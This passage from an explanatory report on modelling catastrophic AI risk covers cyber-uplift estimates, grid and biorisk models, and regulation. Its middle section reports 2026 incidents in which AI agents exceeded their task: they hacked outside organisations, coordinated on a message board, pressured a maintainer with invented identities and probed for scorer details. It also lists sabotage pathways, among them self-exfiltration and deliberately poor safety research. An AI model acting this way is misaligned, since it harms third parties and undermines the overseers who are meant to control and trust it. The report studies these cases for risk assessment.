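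For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of the panel. The researchers prompted it to answer as five invented specialists, such as an experienced tester of company networks. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

A computer simulation combined the experts' answers. In each run, it picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the yearly loss. Many runs together give a spread of possible losses. Using only one expert's ranges in each run keeps that person's view of the scenario intact, whereas mixing answers could combine one expert's idea of a small, skilled gang with another's idea of a large, careless one.

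### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI also ran its simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probability estimates differed from the panel's by less than 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Across the whole model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

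If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. But nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison cannot show which side was more accurate. The nine experts had agreed to spend weeks on AI risk, and they may expect AI to help attackers more than their colleagues do.

Both groups made visible mistakes. One human expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a model that could do harder tasks, even though, according to the prompt, it could also do all the easier ones.

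### Uplift in seven scenarios

In the models, AI at its October 2025 level raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained the increase in all seven, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The two ransomware scenarios suggested that AI would lead to many more successful attacks on small companies but only slightly more on large ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that criminals with AI will move to larger targets. The results for infrastructure were mixed.

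The two falls are surprising because an attacker whom AI hinders could stop using it. The simulated experts' reasons included friction and misleading advice. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the best guess rises.

SaferAI calculates the average for a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, so the average can fall even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline for damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range of $0.4 million to $10 million. The average is $2.4 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI makes a typical attack more damaging then raises the best guess to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.6 million to $1.8 million. The average falls to $1.2 million, so in the model AI halves the damage per attack.

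Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results may still help people compare risks or judge the direction of a change. The two falls are a reason for caution about direction too, at least where simulated experts supplied the figures. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. If one expert expects AI to double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they can look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous.

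### Newer models and older benchmarks

In its estimates for current AI, SaferAI assumed that the best models could complete 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Its estimates for a future model that could complete all the tasks in both were significantly higher.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had solved about 100% of Cybench tasks when given 30 attempts at each. Under SaferAI's stricter definition, a model must succeed more than nine times out of ten. Even so, the October 2025 estimates no longer describe the best models, at least for the factors tied to Cybench. The other factors depend on BountyBench, so a high Cybench score alone does not justify switching to the estimates for a model that can do everything.

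A benchmark that every leading model completes also cannot show which of them is more dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in AISI's simulated company network, where Opus 4.6 had never finished, but full scores on Cybench would not show this difference. SaferAI could replace Cybench with a harder benchmark, though it would then need new estimates from its experts.

### Working back from $100 billion

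SaferAI's method starts with attackers and works forward to an average loss, which reveals little about extreme events. An average loss of $59.4 million a year could come from 27 ordinary attacks a year or from a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $59.4 billion disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges mostly reflect uncertainty about the average and probably understate the risk when rare disasters account for most of it. They recommend modelling such disasters separately.

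*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, works in the opposite direction, from $100 billion in damage to the attack needed to cause it. It concludes that an attacker would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, causing about $1,000 in damage per person.

GovAI estimates that a week without power for 100 million people would be four orders of magnitude worse than any cyberattack on a grid so far. A rough calculation gives a similar result. In December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. The week-long outage would total 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

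Van der Merwe looked for a single technical skill that attackers lack and an AI model might supply, but did not find one. The main constraint appears to be coordination, because attackers would need many different abilities and would have to use them against dozens or even hundreds of targets. This is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' 2017 judgment that a major attack on the grid would take months of planning, significant resources and a wide range of expertise.

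Scale also makes an attack harder to hide. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance each month of discovering any one intrusion. An attacker would have about an 89% chance of keeping a single intrusion hidden for six months (0.98⁶), but only about a 0.2% chance of keeping all 50 intrusions hidden for that long if there were 50 (0.98³⁰⁰). One discovery could lead every company to check its systems.

This finding affects which tests are informative. A model that scores well on isolated technical tasks might do little to remove the main constraint. One that could manage many long operations at once would be more worrying, even if each operation used familiar techniques. Some evidence suggests that AI can make up for a lack of staff, since the lone activist in Anthropic's 2026 report attacked 42 organisations in a month. But those attacks did not have to succeed together, so the failure of about two-thirds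 of them did not undermine the rest.

### Ability and willingness

The states most capable of attacking a grid may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack. GovAI therefore considers their willingness separately, and finds that outside an active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation appears to restrain them considerably.

Suppose a state that attempts an attack has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the chance that it makes an attempt in a peaceful year is 1%. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 0.8%. An AI model that raised the state's chance of success to 95% would raise the risk to 0.95%. If a war raised the chance of an attempt to 20%, the risk would be 16% without the model and 19% with it. In this example, war raises the risk far more than the model does, and a developer's capability tests would provide no information about whether war will break out.

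Less skilled attackers may have fewer reasons to hold back, so giving them the same ability would be a much bigger change. GovAI argues, however, that an AI system that could give them this ability would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. A developer that waited for evidence about the grid might act too late on those dangers.

For both reasons, GovAI considers the $100 billion scenario a poor trigger for costly precautions specific to it. GovAI still finds the scenario useful for studying much smaller blackouts, which utilities have to prepare for. Its judgment does not imply that the grid is safe or that utilities should spend less on protecting it.

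### A $10 billion threshold

GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage may be more useful as capability thresholds because they seem qualitatively easier to carry out. If damage were proportional to the number of people affected, $10 billion would correspond to ten million people losing power for a week. That would still be more than 1,000 times the disruption in Ukraine.

NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, is a precedent outside the grid. Russian military intelligence released it in 2017 to attack Ukraine, but it spread to shipping companies, hospitals and other organisations around the world. The US government estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, the highest figure for any single cyberattack. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused much less damage, about £1.9 billion according to the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit.

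An assessment that uses a $10 billion threshold also has to specify an actor, as NotPetya shows. A leading state caused that much damage with NotPetya years before current AI models existed, so finding that a model could help such a state do it again might reveal little marginal risk. Finding that a model could help ten criminals do it would indicate a new risk. NotPetya also spread by itself, so assessments of where the next loss of this size could occur may be wrong to focus on the power grid. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* programme published a separate risk model for AI-assisted self-spreading programs in July 2026.

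Damage from one attack is easily confused with total damage in a year. An anonymous expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues claimed that attacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which the expert took to be the study's catastrophic level. Murray and colleagues put the total cost of cybercrime in the hundreds of billions. These totals combine a very large number of separate crimes, and victims can recover from most of them with outside help. In a single attack on the grid, the people who would normally help might also have no power. The expert's claim also depends on how much of an attack must involve AI for it to count, and the same problem undermined the MIT working paper on ransomware.

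### The Lloyd's blackout

The best-known estimate of losses from an attack on the power grid comes from *Business Blackout*, a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge. According to Insurance Journal, hackers in the study's scenario cut off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. The estimated cost to the US economy was $243 billion in the main version of the scenario and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme one.

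The Lloyd's scenario affects about as many people as GovAI's, but its cost per person is about $2,600 instead of $1,000. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because Lloyd's included indirect losses to the economy over several years, and the length of a blackout affects losses as much as the number of people it reaches. Comparing "a $100 billion attack" with "a $243 billion attack" would be misleading unless both figures covered the same kinds of loss over the same period.

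Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's used a benchmark of one such attack in 200 years (a 0.5% chance each year) and that insurers could lose about $71 billion. Insurers in Europe must hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, so the benchmark is better read as a planning standard than a measured frequency. Lloyd's considered the attack technically possible but not necessarily likely.

An insurer can use the scenario in the Lloyd's study to check whether it could pay the claims, without estimating how likely the scenario is. An AI developer needs to know how much its model would change that likelihood, which the study doesn't cover.

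### Estimates of epidemic risk

Biological risk models have fewer past attacks to draw on, so they depend even more on expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 people with outstanding forecasting records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025).

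| Condition | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| Without the AI advance | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with safeguards on models and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds. However, the experts estimated how well the safeguards would work without any trial results. Developers can keep a model on their own computers and make its refusals harder to evade, but governments would have to require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. If an equally capable open-weight model were available, the developers' safeguards would lose much of their value and the checks by DNA suppliers would become more important.

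The experts were poor at predicting when the condition would be met. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that AI had already crossed thresholds that they had not expected it to cross until after 2030. This is a reason to doubt their forecasts of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about their estimates of epidemic risk, which require knowledge of laboratories and terrorists. The trial with novices also showed that a high score on a written test falls well short of a successful laboratory project.

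Luca Righetti's model for GovAI, published in December 2025, covers a narrower threat, an epidemic caused by one person acting alone. Righetti supposed that AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and the ten-year chance from about 1.5% to 9.6%.

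Righetti converts the increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability (12,000 ÷ 0.0085) gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Most years would have no additional deaths. The $100 billion is also a yearly average, whereas the $100 billion in the grid study is the damage if the attack happens. The grid attack would have to happen every year to have the same expected cost.

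The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models fell short of Righetti's condition. Even the upper end of its estimate for the core tasks was an increase of 8.9 percentage points, just under Righetti's ten. The trial cannot show whether newer models also fall short.

Six subject specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. They may have agreed partly because they were all looking at the same model. The conditional form of the estimate is still useful because readers can change one input and keep the rest. A developer who doubts the 1.0% can replace the ten percentage points with a trial result, and a biologist who thinks 1.4 million deaths is too high can lower that figure.

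### Starting from the failure

Assessors can also use a pre-mortem to look for scenarios. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a disaster has happened and explain how. The technique needs no precedent or baseline, so it can produce scenarios that SaferAI's first filter would remove. However, it provides no probabilities, and explaining an event tends to make it seem more likely. An assessor could use the explanations to add missing scenarios to a model, then ask people who had not taken part to estimate how likely those scenarios are.

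## When the AI system is the source of the harm

The attackers in SaferAI's and GovAI's models are people or states that want money, secrets or military advantage. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. A threat specification can cover such cases, but some of its entries need to be filled in differently.

### What replaces intent and money

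When the AI system is the source of the harm, the entry under intent should describe the system's propensity, which is its tendency to act in a certain way under stated conditions. Writing "none" is accurate about the people involved but does not help predict what the system will do. Propensity is separate from ability, since a model might be able to break into a hospital's network but never do so unless asked.

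An AI system's permissions, tools, running time and number of copies matter more than its budget. The specification should also name whoever runs the system, because they can withdraw its permissions or stop it.

An AI agent's target is harder to predict than a human attacker's. An extortion group chooses a hospital because it expects the hospital to pay, but an agent may attack whatever seems to block its task. Suppose the six hospitals tell an agent to fill every empty appointment by Friday. The consent form that slows down bookings would not be on a list of the hospitals' most valuable assets, but the agent has more reason to tamper with it than with anything on that list.

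### The incidents of 2026

The table applies these entries to four sets of incidents. It draws on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a technical report by OpenAI, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

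| | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's tests, from April | AISI's tests, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | About 700 agents, some 95% of them running an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model | Mythos 5 (17 actions) and GPT-5.6 Sol (2 actions) | An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards |
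| Instructions | Break into a test program through one specified flaw only | Find hidden text in what the prompt called a simulation without internet access | Solve a cyber range, with internet access and no explicit ban on deceiving outsiders | Research medical spending |
| Target | A company that hosts AI models and data | Three outside organisations | An open-source software project and the people around it | A government website for health statistics |
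| Class of weakness | Login details exposed in public; unknown software flaws | Weak passwords; missing access checks; trust in public software packages | Trust in strangers' contributions | A flaw in a public reporting page |
| Harm | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories | Stolen credentials; access to several hundred rows of data; malicious code on 15 systems | None found; the most serious attempts failed | Agent read non-public statistics and internal files, but apparently no personal data |

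METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many were already confident that their task was impossible. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer, although OpenAI's version of the test included no such check. Organisations that store test answers should expect similar attacks if OpenAI is right. METR's explanation would extend that warning to any organisation that an agent believes, even wrongly, to hold information about how it will be graded.

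Sources also disagree about what the agents understood. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later examined the agents' written reasoning and found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on a shared message board joined in anyway, partly to help the others. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can know it is breaking a rule without wanting to damage anything.

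METR's evidence has limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version.

Nolan (2026) described Anthropic's models as having broken out of an isolated test. Anthropic replied that the models already had internet access, because it and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developer wants. This fits the unreleased test model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that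 model recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Checking the internet connection beforehand could have prevented all three incidents, whatever the models' tendencies.

AISI cannot yet tell when its agents understood they were dealing with real people. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its scope, but others acted the same way with correct instructions.

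The Medicare case is the hardest to attribute to a cyber test, because the agent's task was unrelated to hacking. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another public body. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents entered at least four Australian government sites, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports three.

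OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. During those 30 days, the agency could not fix a flaw that OpenAI already knew about. A specification should therefore record who would notice the harm and how soon they would tell the victim. OpenAI reported a later intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, and credited live monitoring for the speed. Australia now plans to make prompt reporting compulsory.

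The order of events at Hugging Face makes it unlikely that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful products, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents.

### How strong is the tendency?

Ten of AISI's 122 runs (8%) included an unsanctioned action. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

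These rates measure different things. AISI gave the agents internet access and also counted failed attempts. Anthropic counted only break-ins, and its total probably includes many runs in which the model had no reason to look beyond the test. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore not the chance that a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would misbehave.

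OpenAI's figures show how much the conditions matter. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

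A model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A company deciding whether to release the model in that form should use the lower figure, but a company planning its next internal test needs the higher figure, for the model without them.

Money mattered little in these incidents. In one run, Mythos 5 tried to obtain funds for a phone number, failed and managed without one. Running time mattered more. The attack on Hugging Face slowed on 12 July after many agents' runs ended. A group of 700 agents would get the top rating for organisational capacity on Zhang's scale, but an operator can switch them all off at once, whereas the police cannot stop every member of a criminal organisation at once.

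None of these figures estimates an AI system's tendency to cause a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a database to pass a test might or might not disable a hospital for the same reason. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover that question and to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the second question by finding that probing of off-limits systems increased during a training run for the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour.

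### Had anyone named these actors and targets?

Several assessors had already identified AI systems as a possible source of harm. Irregular's 2024 matrix included an AI model acting by itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed loss of control among malfunctions. In May 2026, METR reported that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, behavior similar to what happened in July.

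The targets were less well covered. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios cover targets that human attackers would choose. The DHS category for AI failures concerns AI systems that infrastructure relies on, but the Medicare portal did not rely on the agent that broke into it.

The organisations running the tests had foreseen part of the problem. OpenAI had identified unauthorised network activity as a risk and designed controls to prevent it, but had not expected separate agents to coordinate. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, but had not anticipated that agents would act against real people. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

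Nobody could reasonably have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a scorer, so it is fairer to ask what the people in charge knew beforehand. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to agents in the same kind of test and decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, they found that an internal service had been taken over, and they shut it down. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July after repairs.

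Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have led to an earlier response. Even at the time, the discovery on 5 July was strong evidence that the agents had both the ability and the tendency to take over systems outside their task. It was weaker evidence that they would attack another company.

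### Pathways in developers' risk reports

Some developers now publish reports on how a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) lists several pathways, most of which begin inside the company. The model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant hidden flaws in code, corrupt the training data of later models, copy itself out of the company, or keep running on Anthropic's computers without permission. Other pathways arise when AI developers and major governments use the model.

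The internal targets are fairly specific, so a security team can work out who is able to change training data and who reviews the changes. "Major governments" is much vaguer. It specifies no ministry, decision or weakness, so an official could not tell from it what to protect.

Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. It had found no sign of coherent hidden goals in its tests, doubted that the model could conceal a long, complicated scheme, and expected monitoring and human review to catch many attempts.

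The July incidents expose a gap in the first part of this argument, because they show that a model without hidden goals can still do this kind of harm. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had pursued goals of their own when they broke into the three organisations. They were trying to finish their assigned task. The argument about monitoring holds only when the monitoring is running. OpenAI's automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, but it was not running during the tests. These points do not refute Anthropic's overall rating, since the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

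### RAND's three extinction scenarios

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND examined three ways an AI system might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered diseases, and deliberate overheating of the planet. They started with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for this to happen, and looked for a scenario that would refute it.

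The researchers thought some people would probably survive even an all-out nuclear war. To cause extinction, a disease would have to be extremely lethal and reach isolated communities. If it killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would still be alive, and the AI system would need another way to kill them. Overheating the planet would require industrial production of powerful greenhouse gases until no habitable region remained. The researchers thought extinction would be immensely difficult to cause, but they could not rule out that a disease or overheating would do it.

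In each scenario, the AI system would also need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without human maintenance. Governments can watch for these conditions. AISI's agents tried to deceive people, but none of the 2026 incidents came close to meeting the other three conditions.

### Does a threat need a detailed path?

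Critics find such scenarios too speculative to guide policy. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of extinction from AI. There are no comparable past events and no accepted theory for calculating the probability, and forecasters' personal estimates vary enormously. In their view, a government that based costly restrictions on these estimates would be relying on guesses.

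*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) rejects the demand for a detailed account of how an AI system would cause a catastrophe. A person playing a top chess program can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. By the same reasoning, a system much more capable than people would defeat them in a way they had not thought of. Listing the known routes would understate the risk, because the system could use another.

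The chess comparison assumes that both players start with equal pieces. A program that starts without its queen can lose to a strong player. RAND's conditions show how much an AI system might similarly lack at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable enough system could acquire what it lacked. The two sides disagree mainly about how far intelligence can make up for a shortage of factories, helpers and time.

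The 2026 incidents support part of each position. The agents found routes the testers had not expected, but a general warning that AI might escape would not have helped OpenAI's staff decide which service to isolate or when to stop a run.

How much detail an assessment needs also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they run would block many routes to harm, including some that nobody has listed. A developer can justify these measures with only a broad class of threat, such as "an agent in a test attacks an outside organisation". Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, which would be a far greater burden. Narayanan and Kapoor want better evidence before governments accept burdens on that scale, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect decisive evidence to come too late.

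### Accidents without an attacker

Accidents are easier to specify in detail because they do not adapt to defences. Many happen simply because people rely on a wrong result, without a malicious user or a misaligned system.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) documented such a weakness in a model from the medical software company Epic. Hundreds of US hospitals used the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of 38,455 stays involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of these (67%), although it would have produced alerts for 18% of all stays.

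The study counted missed warnings, not deaths, and doctors may have recognised many of the cases without a warning. A specification would name the model as the actor and give its error rate instead of a propensity. The vulnerability would be that staff take the absence of a warning as a sign that the patient is safe. If this led doctors to overlook an extra 5% of the 1,709 patients, about 85 people would get treatment later than they would have without the model. The hospital would have to weigh that harm against the cases in which a warning led to earlier treatment.

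The same error could affect every hospital that uses the software, whereas an extortion group might target the least prepared ones. The total harm could be large even if people didn't notice any single event. Hospitals could look for this harm by comparing how quickly patients got treatment before and after the software was introduced.

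## What must be written down, and what may be published

The new laws on catastrophic AI risk apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not to developers of narrow tools such as Epic's sepsis model. They determine what those developers must write down about a risk and who may read it. None requires all eight entries of the hospital specification, although the European Union (EU) comes closest to doing so.

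### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter call the code a voluntary tool in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

A developer that signs the code agrees to write scenarios for each systemic risk and base a risk model on them. The code defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, which is hard to do without naming an actor and a target. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors, and the vulnerability of the surroundings a model might affect. But the code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of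 detail, and developers may express the size of a risk in a single word, such as "moderate".

The code is much more exact about people who might steal a model than about people who might misuse one. Developers must state which threat actors their security measures should stop, including insiders and outside groups. The code's definition of the outside group nearly matches RAND's OC3 level, but gives the budget in euros. The code has no such definition for people who misuse a model, so a developer could describe a thief in detail and write only "malicious actors" for everyone else.

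The developer puts its results in a Model Report, which it normally has to submit to the EU's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Two of the required entries would improve most threat specifications. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, so readers know what evidence should change the judgement. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months.

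### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and the protection of unreleased models, but threat actors, targets and vulnerabilities are not among them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires developers to describe them "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, follows California's wording closely. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical.

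Zhang found three company frameworks that described no attacker at all, and nothing in these laws clearly requires a developer to add one.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's amended act became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law takes effect on the same date, with some duties following a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

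| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society that can spread at scale; no fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Actors, targets and vulnerabilities | Scenarios and risk models; named threat actors for theft of the model | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
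| Who receives the assessment | AI Office gets the full report; the public gets a summary where necessary | Public gets summaries; the state emergency office gets summaries about the developer's internal use | Public gets summaries; an office in the financial regulator gets those on internal use | Public gets summaries; the state emergency agency gets those on internal use; an auditor sees unredacted documents |
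| What the developer may remove | From the public summary: details that would weaken safeguards, and commercial secrets. From the full report: only what national security law requires | From published documents: trade secrets, and details that would harm its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law | Same as California | Same as California |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; published July 2025 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

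### What the harm definitions leave out

The states set a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the UK's National Risk Register. The hospital scenario, with about ten deaths, would exceed the states' threshold if the closures also caused 41 serious injuries.

Even then, the scenario would probably fall outside the definition. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An extortion group that chose the hospitals and approved each main step would be supervising the model, regardless of how many patients died. The EU code has no such condition, and its cyberattack category includes making attacks easier for malicious actors to carry out and increasing the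 damage they can do. The hospital scenario therefore fits a European assessment much better than a Californian one.

The states also count only damage to or loss of property. A long blackout does much of its harm by stopping people from working, so it is unclear how much of the $100 billion in GovAI's grid scenario would count.

The state laws set a stricter baseline than some developers do. They exclude risks from information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore could not claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This limits "risk creep", where the baseline moves with each release.

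The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. No one has reported any injuries from the AI agents' break-ins at outside organisations in 2026. The state laws would require a report of such a case only if it did catastrophic damage or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code sets deadlines for reporting to the authorities of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its reporting rules would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian health agency sooner about the flaw in the agency's website.

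Federal guidance covers attackers more directly. In July 2024, NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), which advises developers to draw up threat profiles describing who might misuse a model and how. A second draft in January 2025 added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The guidance is voluntary, but the state laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards. A finished standard on threat profiles could therefore lead developers to describe attackers in their frameworks without a change to the laws.

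### Which facts help an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds. Details of a flaw in a hospital's login page are a data hazard, because an attacker can use them. The idea that one software supplier could give access to hundreds of hospitals is an idea hazard, because it may help an attacker even without technical details. An attention hazard arises when warnings show attackers which of many known ideas experts take most seriously.

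*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) recommends considering information hazards before research begins, comparing how much a fact would help good and bad actors, and releasing it in the way that most favours the good ones.

Suppose 500 hospitals share a weakness and each has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked this year, so the expected number of hospitals successfully attacked is five. A public warning leads 300 of them to remove the weakness but doubles the chance at the other 200 to 2%, so the expected number falls to four. If only 200 hospitals had removed the weakness, the expected number would have risen to six (300 × 2%). Whether the warning helps or harms depends on how many hospitals act on it, and telling them privately beforehand makes the warning more likely to help.

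Four kinds of entry are usually safe to publish. The class of actor reveals little, because extortion groups know their own size and skill. A general statement of harm gives them no new information, because they can read in newspapers what happens when a hospital closes its emergency department. The baseline describes what such groups already do, and the confidence entry mainly describes the assessor's evidence.

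The vulnerability entry needs more care. "Outdated software" describes many hospitals, but naming the product and a hospital that runs it would save an attacker from having to search for a target. The step that attackers find hardest can be even more sensitive, because a group that has failed several times may not know why. A detailed risk model may reveal this step, since help from AI often increases the chance of success most there.

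Whether an entry is safe to publish depends more on its level of detail than on which field it belongs to. GovAI published its finding that coordination is the main obstacle to a $100 billion attack on the grid, but reading this doesn't help a group without hundreds of skilled people overcome that obstacle. Baselines are normally harmless, but one that explained exactly where past attackers went wrong would be riskier. Rankings of likely attacks also need care, because attackers can respond to them.

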